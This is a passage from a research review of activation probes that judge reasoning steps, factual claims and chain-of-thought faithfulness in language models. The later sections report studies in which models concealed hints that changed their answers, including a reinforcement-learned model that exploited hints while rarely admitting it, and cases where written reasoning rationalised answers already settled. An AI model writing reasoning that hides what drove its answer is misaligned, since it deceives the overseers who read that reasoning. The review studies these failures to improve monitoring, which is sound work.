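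*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested the frozen version on factual claims instead of reasoning steps. The model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When one probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes, reading a frozen copy of the original model, rewarded good retractions and corrections. Their training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The full reward also included the original model's ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic.

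After 360 training steps, the model made 10% fewer false claims in its ordinary responses. It made 58% fewer when the probes also flagged claims during writing and selected the best of 32 corrections. The trained model made about 63 claims per response, almost the same as before, so the drop in false claims did not come from saying less. Its scores on general benchmarks also changed little, and Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that it had learned to evade the probes.

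The reward probes also withstood being used to choose among corrections from the original model. Results kept improving up to 256 samples, where they were nearly 15 percentage points better than with Gemma's own written ratings. After training, the corrections that the probes selected were almost equally successful whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The probes therefore still worked after this amount of training, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could change the result. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the outcome, so the evaluation could miss an error that Gemini shares with the probes.

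*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* comes closer to mathematical reasoning but uses a probe for something other than the reward. In this method, called POISE, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had a probe predict how often the current generator would solve each problem. A separate program checks the answers. Training then uses the difference between the actual reward and the prediction:

A = R − b

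If the answer is correct (R = 1) and the probe predicted a 60% success rate (b = 0.6), then A = 0.4. Each prediction comes from the activations of a different attempt at the same problem, so an attempt cannot affect its own baseline. Choi and colleagues keep retraining the probe on recent attempts and report that its estimates remained stable as the generator changed. This suggests that regular retraining can deal with changing activations. The setup does not test reward hacking, because inflating the probe's prediction would not increase the generator's reward.

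Most of the evidence on probes that judge whether reasoning is correct comes from using them to select among sampled solutions. When SWIFT, the judge by Guo and colleagues, was used to select solutions from Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, accuracy was still rising as the number of solutions increased from 16 to 64. There is little evidence on what happens when such a probe supplies the reward for training, so it is unknown whether it would resist reward hacking better than a PRM.

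## Testing what a probe has learned

A probe with a high AUROC has learned something that correlates with its labels, but that could be trace length or problem topic rather than reasoning quality. Five checks help distinguish these possibilities.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the probe with a strong text baseline | Visible features of the trace predict the label about as well |
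| Control for length, position and difficulty | The probe's ranking depends on one of these |
| Hold out whole problems | The probe recognises problems from its training data |
| Hold out whole domains | The probe relies on features of one dataset or subject |
| Test on the exact target claimed | The probe predicts something related to the target instead |

Subhnil and colleagues ran all of these tests except the one on other domains. They sampled 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. About a fifth of the 4B model's traces and about a sixth of the 8B model's were wrong.

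They used rollouts to sort the wrong traces into the three types described earlier. A trace is a capability gap if the problem is beyond the generator's ability, a near miss if it stays recoverable to the end, and a lost recovery (PIT) if one step makes it unrecoverable. For the 8B model, about 53% of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were lost recoveries and 9% were near misses.

### A strong text baseline

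The study's main probe is a small transformer that reads activations from two layers at one token per step. It learns to predict whether the final answer is correct. On new problems, its AUROC at the last step was 0.81 for both models.

The text baseline is a gradient-boosted classifier that does not use the activations. It uses eleven features of the trace, such as the number of sentences, the frequency of checking and backtracking, and the position of the final answer. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

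Subhnil and colleagues decided before the test that a probe would need a lead of at least 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. The actual lead was about 0.035 for both models, so the probe failed. It would have passed against a weaker baseline, logistic regression on the same eleven features, which scored only 0.75 and 0.74.

The probe's lead is smaller than the conventional 0.05 margin but is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the activations contain information that the eleven features miss. A PRM given the whole text might also capture that information.

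### Length, position and difficulty

Hard problems tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so a probe can predict errors from length or difficulty alone. Subhnil and colleagues used a regression to remove the part of the probe's score predictable from trace length, difficulty, the source of the problem and two properties of the answer. AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model. The probe therefore uses more than these variables. The regression may also have removed some real skill, because a probe that recognised flawed reasoning would also give lower scores on hard problems.

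Position had a larger effect. In 8B traces, the probe's score was on average 0.035 lower at the step where recovery was lost than at the trace's other steps. But such steps tend to come late, and the gap shrank to 0.005 when they were compared only with steps at a similar position. For the 4B model, this position-matched comparison showed no clear difference.

A probe can detect the format of a problem rather than the kind of reasoning used to solve it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation) in Qwen3-14B. They took 250 questions of each kind, using a different dataset for each. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. After they regressed out the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy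 fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that no geometry specific to reasoning remains after information about the dataset is removed from the activations, but their experiment cannot establish this. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing information about the dataset also removes information about the label. The probe was also applied to the last token of the question, before the model had started to answer. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy is uninformative when format and label always go together. A better test would use several datasets for each kind of reasoning and hold some of them out for testing.

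### Held-out problems

Subhnil and colleagues also split their data by trace instead of by problem to measure the effect of leakage. Under this split, 97.6% of validation traces shared a problem with at least one training trace. AUROC rose by less than 0.01, so they could easily have dismissed the leak.

The leak had a greater effect on a finer measurement. The researchers counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe scored it at 0.5 or higher. They then measured how much more often the probe missed lost recoveries than near misses, after controlling for length, difficulty and two other variables. For the 4B model, the gap was 8.5 percentage points with the leak and 3.7 without it. They had decided in advance to count only a gap of at least 8 points as an effect, so the leak would have reversed their conclusion.

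### Held-out domains

New problems from the same dataset are still an easy test. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers, using training data that was increasingly different from the test data. The tasks were question answering and summarisation, not step-by-step reasoning.

Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, starts by discarding the answers that the probe rates as least reliable and tracking the average quality of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

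PRR = ( A_probe − A_random ) / ( A_perfect − A_random )

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. The table gives the results for short answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Uhead is an attention-based probe that preceded ReProbe, and the last column uses only the probability Llama assigned to its own answer.

| Training data | Small network on a middle layer | Uhead, one layer | Answer probability (no training) |
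|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Both probes beat the answer probability only when they had trained on the test dataset. Without that training, the middle-layer probe's score on long answers fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, but the answer probability was also no better than guessing on those answers. The drops were generally smaller when the answers were graded by a language model rather than with an automatic consistency score, so their size depends partly on how one defines a correct answer.

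The choice of layer and tokens affected a probe's score more when its training data came from a different task. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.58 on its own dataset and one on the last layer scored 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, the scores were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the activations of all the answer's tokens was hardly better than using the last token on the probe's own dataset (0.58 against 0.57), but clearly better after a change of task (0.25 against 0.09). A developer who chooses the layer and tokens using validation data from the training set could easily choose ones that work poorly on other tasks.

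These results seem to conflict with those for ReProbe, which was trained on mathematics but ranked steps well in planning and general questions. ReProbe's design may explain part of the difference, since it averages over tokens and its best version uses every layer. It was also trained on about 32,000 traces, while Stacey and colleagues normally used 1,800 examples per probe. But more data may not be enough, because Stacey and colleagues saw similar patterns with two or four times as many examples.

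The tests also differ. In ReProbe's test, the subject matter changed, but the generator and the labelling instructions stayed the same. The PRMs it beat were also tested outside their own subject, so its lead doesn't show that its accuracy held up. PR-AUC measures only how well a judge ranks steps. A probe can rank steps well in a new domain while its scores are far too high or low, as happened when Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved a probe from logic questions to AIME. A cut-off that works for ReProbe on mathematics might therefore need adjusting for trip planning. CRV, the graph-based method, often failed even to rank steps well on a new kind of problem.

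### Adjusting to new data

One remedy is to rely on the probe less when the data is unfamiliar. Stacey and colleagues built a hybrid that gives more weight to the answer probability the further an answer's activations lie from the training data. On short answers by Llama, it scored between 0.57 and 0.61 under every kind of shift, which is much better than the probe alone but hardly better than the answer probability alone. The hybrid did not work for long answers.

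Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, instead let the probe's weights change while it reads a trace. Their probe decides when a model can stop reasoning because it has reached a correct answer. In the simplest version, the probe scores step t from its average activations hₜ and then updates its weights:

sₜ = σ( Wₜ₋₁ · hₜ + b )

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − 2η sₜ² (1 − sₜ) hₜ

Here η is the learning rate, 0.01 in the experiments. The update is one step of gradient descent on sₜ², which trains the probe as if the current answer were wrong until the probe stops the trace. This lowers the score of later steps with similar activations, so a step must differ from earlier ones to score high. Training on many problems finds starting weights from which these updates work well.

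The researchers chose the stopping score using 1,000 separate problems, so that with 95% confidence the probe would stop too early on at most 10% of problems. This guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same distribution. The table gives the share of steps saved, with the share of early stops on a wrong answer in brackets. The compressed version first maps the activations to 128 numbers.

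| Test problems | Fixed probe | Adaptive probe | Adaptive probe, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 38.0% (10.5%) | 47.5% (11.0%) | 41.4% (10.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% (0.8%) | 63.7% (2.3%) | 67.0% (2.1%) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.3% (27.0%) | 71.5% (30.0%) | 66.5% (21.0%) |
| Average of five new datasets | 26.7% (7.6%) | 42.2% (11.6%) | 40.4% (7.6%) |

The MATH-500 result exaggerates the gain because the fixed probe's stopping score was far too high there. Its error rate was only 0.8%, so it could have used a lower score and saved more steps. The averages are better evidence because the error rates match. On average, the compressed version saved 40.4% of steps and the fixed probe saved 26.7%.

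On GPQA, every version stopped too early at least twice as often as the 10% target allowed. Adapting the probe made it more efficient on new data but did not restore the guarantee. The error rates also exclude problems that the model never solved. The probe judges only whether to stop, so the experiment did not test whether the same updates would help find faulty steps.

### The exact target

A label for one final answer can stand for different quantities. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes the chance that a particular response is correct from the chance, μ, that a new response to the same problem would be correct (the continuation value at step 0). Suppose μ is 0.3 and the model happens to give a wrong response. A perfect judge of that response gives it a score of 0, yet there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of 16 new attempts would succeed.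 Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve each MATH-500 problem within 64 attempts. Predictions from a perfect verdict on one response had a mean squared error of 0.154, while those from a probe trained to estimate μ had an error of 0.013. Neither judge is better in general, because one assesses a particular response and the other estimates the model's chance of success on the problem.

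The probe by Subhnil and colleagues learned to predict whether the final answer would be correct. A developer might also hope to use a low score as a sign that a trace can no longer recover. The table shows how often the probe missed each type of failure at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Failure type | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost recovery | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

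The rates are high partly because correct 8B traces outnumber wrong ones by almost five to one, so a well-calibrated probe that is unsure about a trace will usually score it above 0.5. A higher cut-off would catch more failures but also flag more correct traces.

The order of the failure types is more surprising, and it doesn't depend on that cut-off. Given one lost recovery and one near miss from the 8B model, the probe scored the lost recovery higher 76% of the time. The gap in miss rates was still 12.5 percentage points after the controls. One possible explanation is that in a lost recovery the model has often settled firmly on a wrong answer, while in a near miss it has not yet settled.

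The order reversed when Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations, using rollout success rates instead of the final label as targets for wrong traces. This probe scored the lost recovery higher than the near miss only 40% of the time. Its training targets largely favor this order, since a near miss by definition still has some successful rollouts at the end and a lost recovery has almost none. The second probe also had access to later steps, weighted its examples differently and followed another training schedule, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. A probe's ranking of failures can therefore come from its training and need not be the model's own assessment of them.

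Capability gaps and lost recoveries were harder to tell apart. For the 8B model, a classifier on transcoder features from the finished traces reached an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines that did not use activations. That lead of 0.055 was just above the margin, while the classifier's lead of 0.049 for the 4B model was just below it. The same classifier did worse than the baselines on ordinary activations.

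### Locating the step where recovery was lost

Finding the decisive step is a harder test. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that knows only the number of steps, L:

t = round( f × (L − 1) )

The rule picks the step a fraction f of the way through a trace, with f chosen on other problems. If f is 0.75, for example, it picks step 12 in a trace of 17 steps. The rule works fairly well because recovery is typically lost 70% to 75% of the way through. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled step.

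| Probe's training target | Generator | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step where recovery was lost | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Rollout success rates | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final answers | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Rollout success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The probe trained directly on the step came close to the rule but didn't beat it in any of ten runs. In each run, about a third of the steps were found by only one of the two, so the probe was not simply copying the rule. Someone who always knew which to trust would find almost two-thirds of the steps, though some of that gain would be luck. Averaging five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup and by 1.7 points under another, though the smaller gain could be chance.

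The 4B probe trained on rollout rates shows that good results on one task can hide a failure on another. Its score at the last tested point separated near misses from lost recoveries with an AUROC of 0.91, but its estimates of the measured rates at individual steps had a higher average absolute error than always guessing zero. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because this measure favours guessing zero when many of the rates are zero.

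These results do not show that the activations lack the information. In about half of the traces, an extraction error meant that the activations for the final step came from an earlier step, and Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. The labels are also noisy because each point had only 4 to 16 rollouts. Of 815 lost recoveries in a smaller set of labels, 84 had a different failure type in the main set. The researchers think this noise matters more than the position error, and nobody knows how high a perfect judge would score against such labels. All the traces also came from one model family working on hard mathematics.

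### Locating the first local error

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report more success with a different target, the first locally wrong step. They treat the activations of successive steps as a path and look for a sudden departure from the path of correct reasoning. They prove that this method locates the first error if the error moves the activations further than any correct step before it, but whether real errors do this has to be tested empirically.

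They built two judges, which they call a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the step labels even during testing. It measures each step's activations relative to the average of the correct steps in the same trace and projects them onto 16 directions. These are the leading eigenvectors of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

where μ₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance for first errors, μ₀ and C₀ are those for correct steps, and α is 1. The formula favours directions in which errors stand out and correct steps vary little. A small neural network then scores the step from its position, how far it has moved since the last step and how sharply it has turned.

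The student is a recurrent network that learns from the labels and the teacher's scores. At test time it needs only the raw activations of a finished trace, so a developer could use it in practice. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps, then the accuracy in locating the first error.

| Judge | *ProcessBench* | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses labels) | 0.910, 68.7% | 0.985, 88.4% |
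| Student | 0.750, 34.4% | 0.998, 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.678, 24.4% | 0.913, 68.8% |
| Token entropy | 0.571, 46.3% | 0.545, 43.8% |

The student was almost perfect on PRM800K, but on *ProcessBench* it located the first error less often than token entropy did. The baselines don't include a rule based on a step's position, which could do well here. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so later steps are more likely to be labeled wrong. If the PRM800K traces in the experiment stop at the first error, as the human labels do, a rule that picks the last step would find the error in nearly every faulty solution.

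The student did not transfer to other models or new datasets. Its AUROC fell from about 0.94 on the model it was trained on (Qwen, Llama or Mistral) to between 0.33 and 0.59 on the other two, as one would expect of a probe moved to another generator. On new datasets, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63.

The teacher's AUROC stayed above 0.90 on every model. On new datasets it ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, with the lowest on *ProcessBench*, so even the teacher transferred unevenly.

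The teacher's use of labels also inflates its results. It measures each step's distance from the average of the correct steps, which includes the correct steps themselves, so wrong steps would tend to lie further away even if the activations were random noise. With n correct steps, the expected squared distance of a wrong step would be (n + 1)/(n − 1) times that of a correct one, which is twice as large when n is 3. Alvarez and Baheri present the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the activations, not as a usable detector. A control with random vectors would measure how much of its accuracy comes from the labels.

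The difference in targets partly explains why these results differ from those of Subhnil and colleagues. In the earlier factorisation example, the first local error is the wrong sign at step 3, but recovery is lost only at step 5. Activations could register that a statement conflicts with the previous line without indicating whether the generator will later correct the error. The traces also differ, since *ProcessBench* has much shorter solutions and steps.

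The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained on the decisive step had access to the whole trace, including any repair, and still did no better than the length rule. The student has not been compared with such a rule. To find out which target can be predicted better from activations, researchers would need to label both targets on the same traces and fit a separate length rule for each.

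## When the written steps do not match the computation

The judges described so far are used to find steps that are wrong or that lead to a wrong answer. Faithfulness is a separate property, the extent to which a trace's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A flawless derivation can be unfaithful because it played no part in how the model chose its answer.

### Incorrect steps and unfaithful steps

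In an example from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra question. When the prompt hinted at the correct answer, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. The hint had probably settled the answer before the model wrote the derivation.

Validity and faithfulness combine in four ways:

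| | The step helped produce the answer | The step did not help produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A model adds 5 and 9, writes 14 and uses the 14 in its next line | Llama derives B after the hint has settled the answer |
| Invalid | A model multiplies a daily amount by 30 to get a weekly total and gives the result as its answer | A model writes a false sum, ignores it and still gives the right answer |

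Researchers can produce the last case by inserting errors into a reasoning trace. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models sometimes still reach the correct answer.

A PRM that reads the text can in principle catch both kinds of invalid step, because validity depends only on the problem and the preceding steps. The text alone does not establish whether the model used a valid step, and a PRM trained on local validity should give the step a high score either way. The text may still contain clues, such as an answer that comes before its derivation. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate whole traces for unfaithfulness without seeing the correct answers. Against human labels, its AUROC was 0.830 on traces with correct answers and 0.679 on traces with wrong answers.

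The human labels came from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) and covered 1,303 traces from four models.

| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Part of this association comes from how unfaithfulness is defined. *FaithCoT-Bench* counts reasoning as unfaithful if it justifies a predetermined answer, but also if it contains gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Many of these flaws would also fail a validity check. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead used numerical measures of unfaithfulness and found no consistent association with correct answers across models and datasets.

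### Evidence that traces can be unfaithful

Most tests change something in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. For example, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

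Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that training on outcomes improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

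Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards wrong answers. The table shows how often the traces acknowledged a hint that had apparently changed the answer. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. A second method searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords first |
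|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The keyword search and Claude disagreed most about the professor hint. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude judged whether the trace relied on the professor's opinion. By Claude's judgments, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the method of judging as well as the model.

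Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since a model whose answers vary among four options will sometimes give the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports unfaithful traces found without adding hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

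The researchers sampled ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair of questions if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to that kind of question. They flagged 13.5% of the 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates are not directly comparable to the much higher rates from hint tests, which count only the cases in which a hint changed the answer.

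Some flagged pairs may be faithful. In the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs used different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but the same type of argument. If the wording of a question leads a model to recall a wrong date and reason from it, the trace is incorrect but faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, because the changed facts so often supported the answer the model was biased towards. Differences in recall also cannot explain the median of 18% of flagged pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

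They also found unjustified leaps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried a single example with n = 2, then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. A PRM could flag this claim as unsupported, even though it cannot detect how Claude arrived at its answer.

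Other work looks for answers that a model has settled on early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from part of its trace. They also stopped the model early and made it answer, and used a second model to check the text so far for a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers often gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the text reached a conclusion. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the second model improved at almost the same rate.

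The rest of the trace can still be faithful after an early answer, because the model may go on to check that answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) likewise says that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful.

Changing the early decision is a stronger test. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They then shifted the activations along the direction associated with that decision. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

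### Hidden error awareness

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that models internally detect errors that they do not report in their output. They trained a linear probe on solutions to 100 MATH problems to predict from the last token's activations whether the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC on 200 other problems was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's own confidence rating. The average confidence rating was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

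The AUROC of 0.95 is the best of five held-out results, and the other four models scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Higher figures for some larger models come from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, which the researchers also used to choose the layer. Such figures can overstate performance on new problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC fell to 0.724 from 0.918 in cross-validation.

Some of the solutions may have been wrong because they were unfinished. The researchers list limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. If many solutions hit the limit, a probe at the last token could do well by detecting that the text had stopped before an answer.

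The evidence that the signal appears early comes from a separate test. Using only the end of the first step, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840). Yuan and colleagues describe this as 98% of full-trace performance, but the full-trace figure in that test, on 89 examples, was 0.800 rather than 0.95. A text classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.590 on the first step, so the reported advantage of 0.20 over text applies to the first step, not to the headline result.

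They made four attempts to use the signal to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The simplest, steering, changes the activations during generation:

h′ = h − α ( h · ŵ ) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the change. The other attempts used the probe to choose among solutions, asked the model to revise its work, and mixed activations from a correct solution into a new one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

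| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, from none to α = 8 | 53 → 47 | 60 → 64 |
| Best of 12: random choice, probe, majority vote | 56, 62, 75 | 72, 70, 75 |
| Revising every solution | 60 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| Mixing in equal parts of a correct solution's activations | 65 → 0 | 33 → 7 |

Weaker steering raised the 3B model's accuracy by at most three points. Asking for a revision only when the solution was actually wrong raised accuracy by one point, so better error detection would hardly have helped the revisions. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. However, those percentages are consistent with a set of only 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two problems.

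Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but their experiments show only that these methods did not reliably turn it into better answers. Mixing activations from two solutions can disrupt a model whatever the activations represent, so a collapse to 0% is weak evidence about the error direction. The signal also failed to improve best-of-N selection, whereas SWIFT, a linear judge that Guo and colleagues trained on 48,000 solutions, did improve it. A probe trained on one solution to each of 100 problems may mostly learn which problems are hard, which does not help it choose among solutions to the same problem.

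### Difficulty and the choice of text baseline

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how difficulty can produce a high AUROC. Let λ be the share of right–wrong pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. Then

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

A score that depends only on the problem has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when comparing solutions to the same problem. The main test by Yuan and colleagues used one solution per problem, so it included no such comparisons (λ = 0) and cannot separate information about the problem from information about the attempt.

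Bulut used only the results of other attempts at the same problems to predict which of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.873. He also reconstructed a probe from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which had reached 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. On solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, his version reached 0.849 when comparing solutions across problems, but 0.496 when comparing solutions to the same problem. A probe trained on differences within problems did slightly better on the same-problem comparison, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. These tests covered only mathematics, and the within-problem results come from 22 problems.

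Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using 13 to 24 usable problems for each of four models. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

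| Model | d | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was in the opposite direction, though it could easily be chance. The probes seem to detect something about individual solutions in some models, but much less than 0.95 suggests. Bulut notes that this control used complete traces, so it does not show that the first-step signal persists under it.

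A probe's advantage over text baselines is also weak evidence that the model is concealing errors in its written reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes beat word-frequency and length baselines before the model had written anything, when there was no reasoning in which to hide an error. Subhnil and colleagues found that a probe's advantage shrank when they replaced a simple text baseline with a stronger one.

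In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) compared a probe with a language model fine-tuned to read the same text. The generator was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. Kirin used the first 48 tokens of answers to synthetic logic questions, leaving out any that had already stated a conclusion. The fine-tuned text reader did about as well as the probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. The probe therefore detected some early information about the attempt, but a capable reader could find much of it in the text.

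### What the activations can hide

Since the weights θ and the text s that a generator has read and written determine its activations, the activations cannot reveal more than the text does. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another,

I( Y ; h_θ(s) ) ≤ I( Y ; s )

where Y is the label. A reader with unlimited ability could therefore match any probe from the text alone, provided it saw everything the generator saw. In practice, a PRM that receives only the problem and the trace may lack a hint that was in the generator's prompt.

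A probe has an advantage when the generator's weights make information easy to read, such as the probabilities of tokens that the generator almost wrote. A PRM would have to predict from the text what probabilities a different model assigned to those tokens.

How much the generator's activations help depends on what is being judged. A sufficiently capable reader can judge local validity without them. Continuation value and faithfulness depend on the generator itself, so its activations may contain information about them that another model would find hard to infer.

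Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's activations do. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or a different model given the same question. Over all questions, the other models' activations usually worked about as well.

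The models tended to succeed on the same questions, which could hide any advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its success. The researchers therefore also compared predictions on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none in mathematics. The probes read only the questions, so a model's activations might become more informative once it starts reasoning. Before then, another model's activations seem to predict its success in mathematics about as well as its own.

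### What a correctness probe says about faithfulness

A probe trained on correctness labels learns to give valid steps high scores, whether or not the model used them. It may still appear to detect unfaithfulness. In the *FaithCoT-Bench* data, unfaithful traces more often end in wrong answers, so answer correctness alone predicts unfaithfulness with an AUROC of about 0.70. It cannot distinguish faithful from unfaithful traces when all the answers are correct.

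Yuan and colleagues call a trace unfaithful if the model reports high confidence and the probe gives a high error score. They found that 65% of the wrong traces met this definition. In one example, 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day. The model correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get a weekly total of 7,800. The probe gave an error score of 0.932, while the model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. The model was overconfident, but its answer is the product it wrote down, so the trace may well be faithful. The error is also visible in the text, so a PRM could find it.

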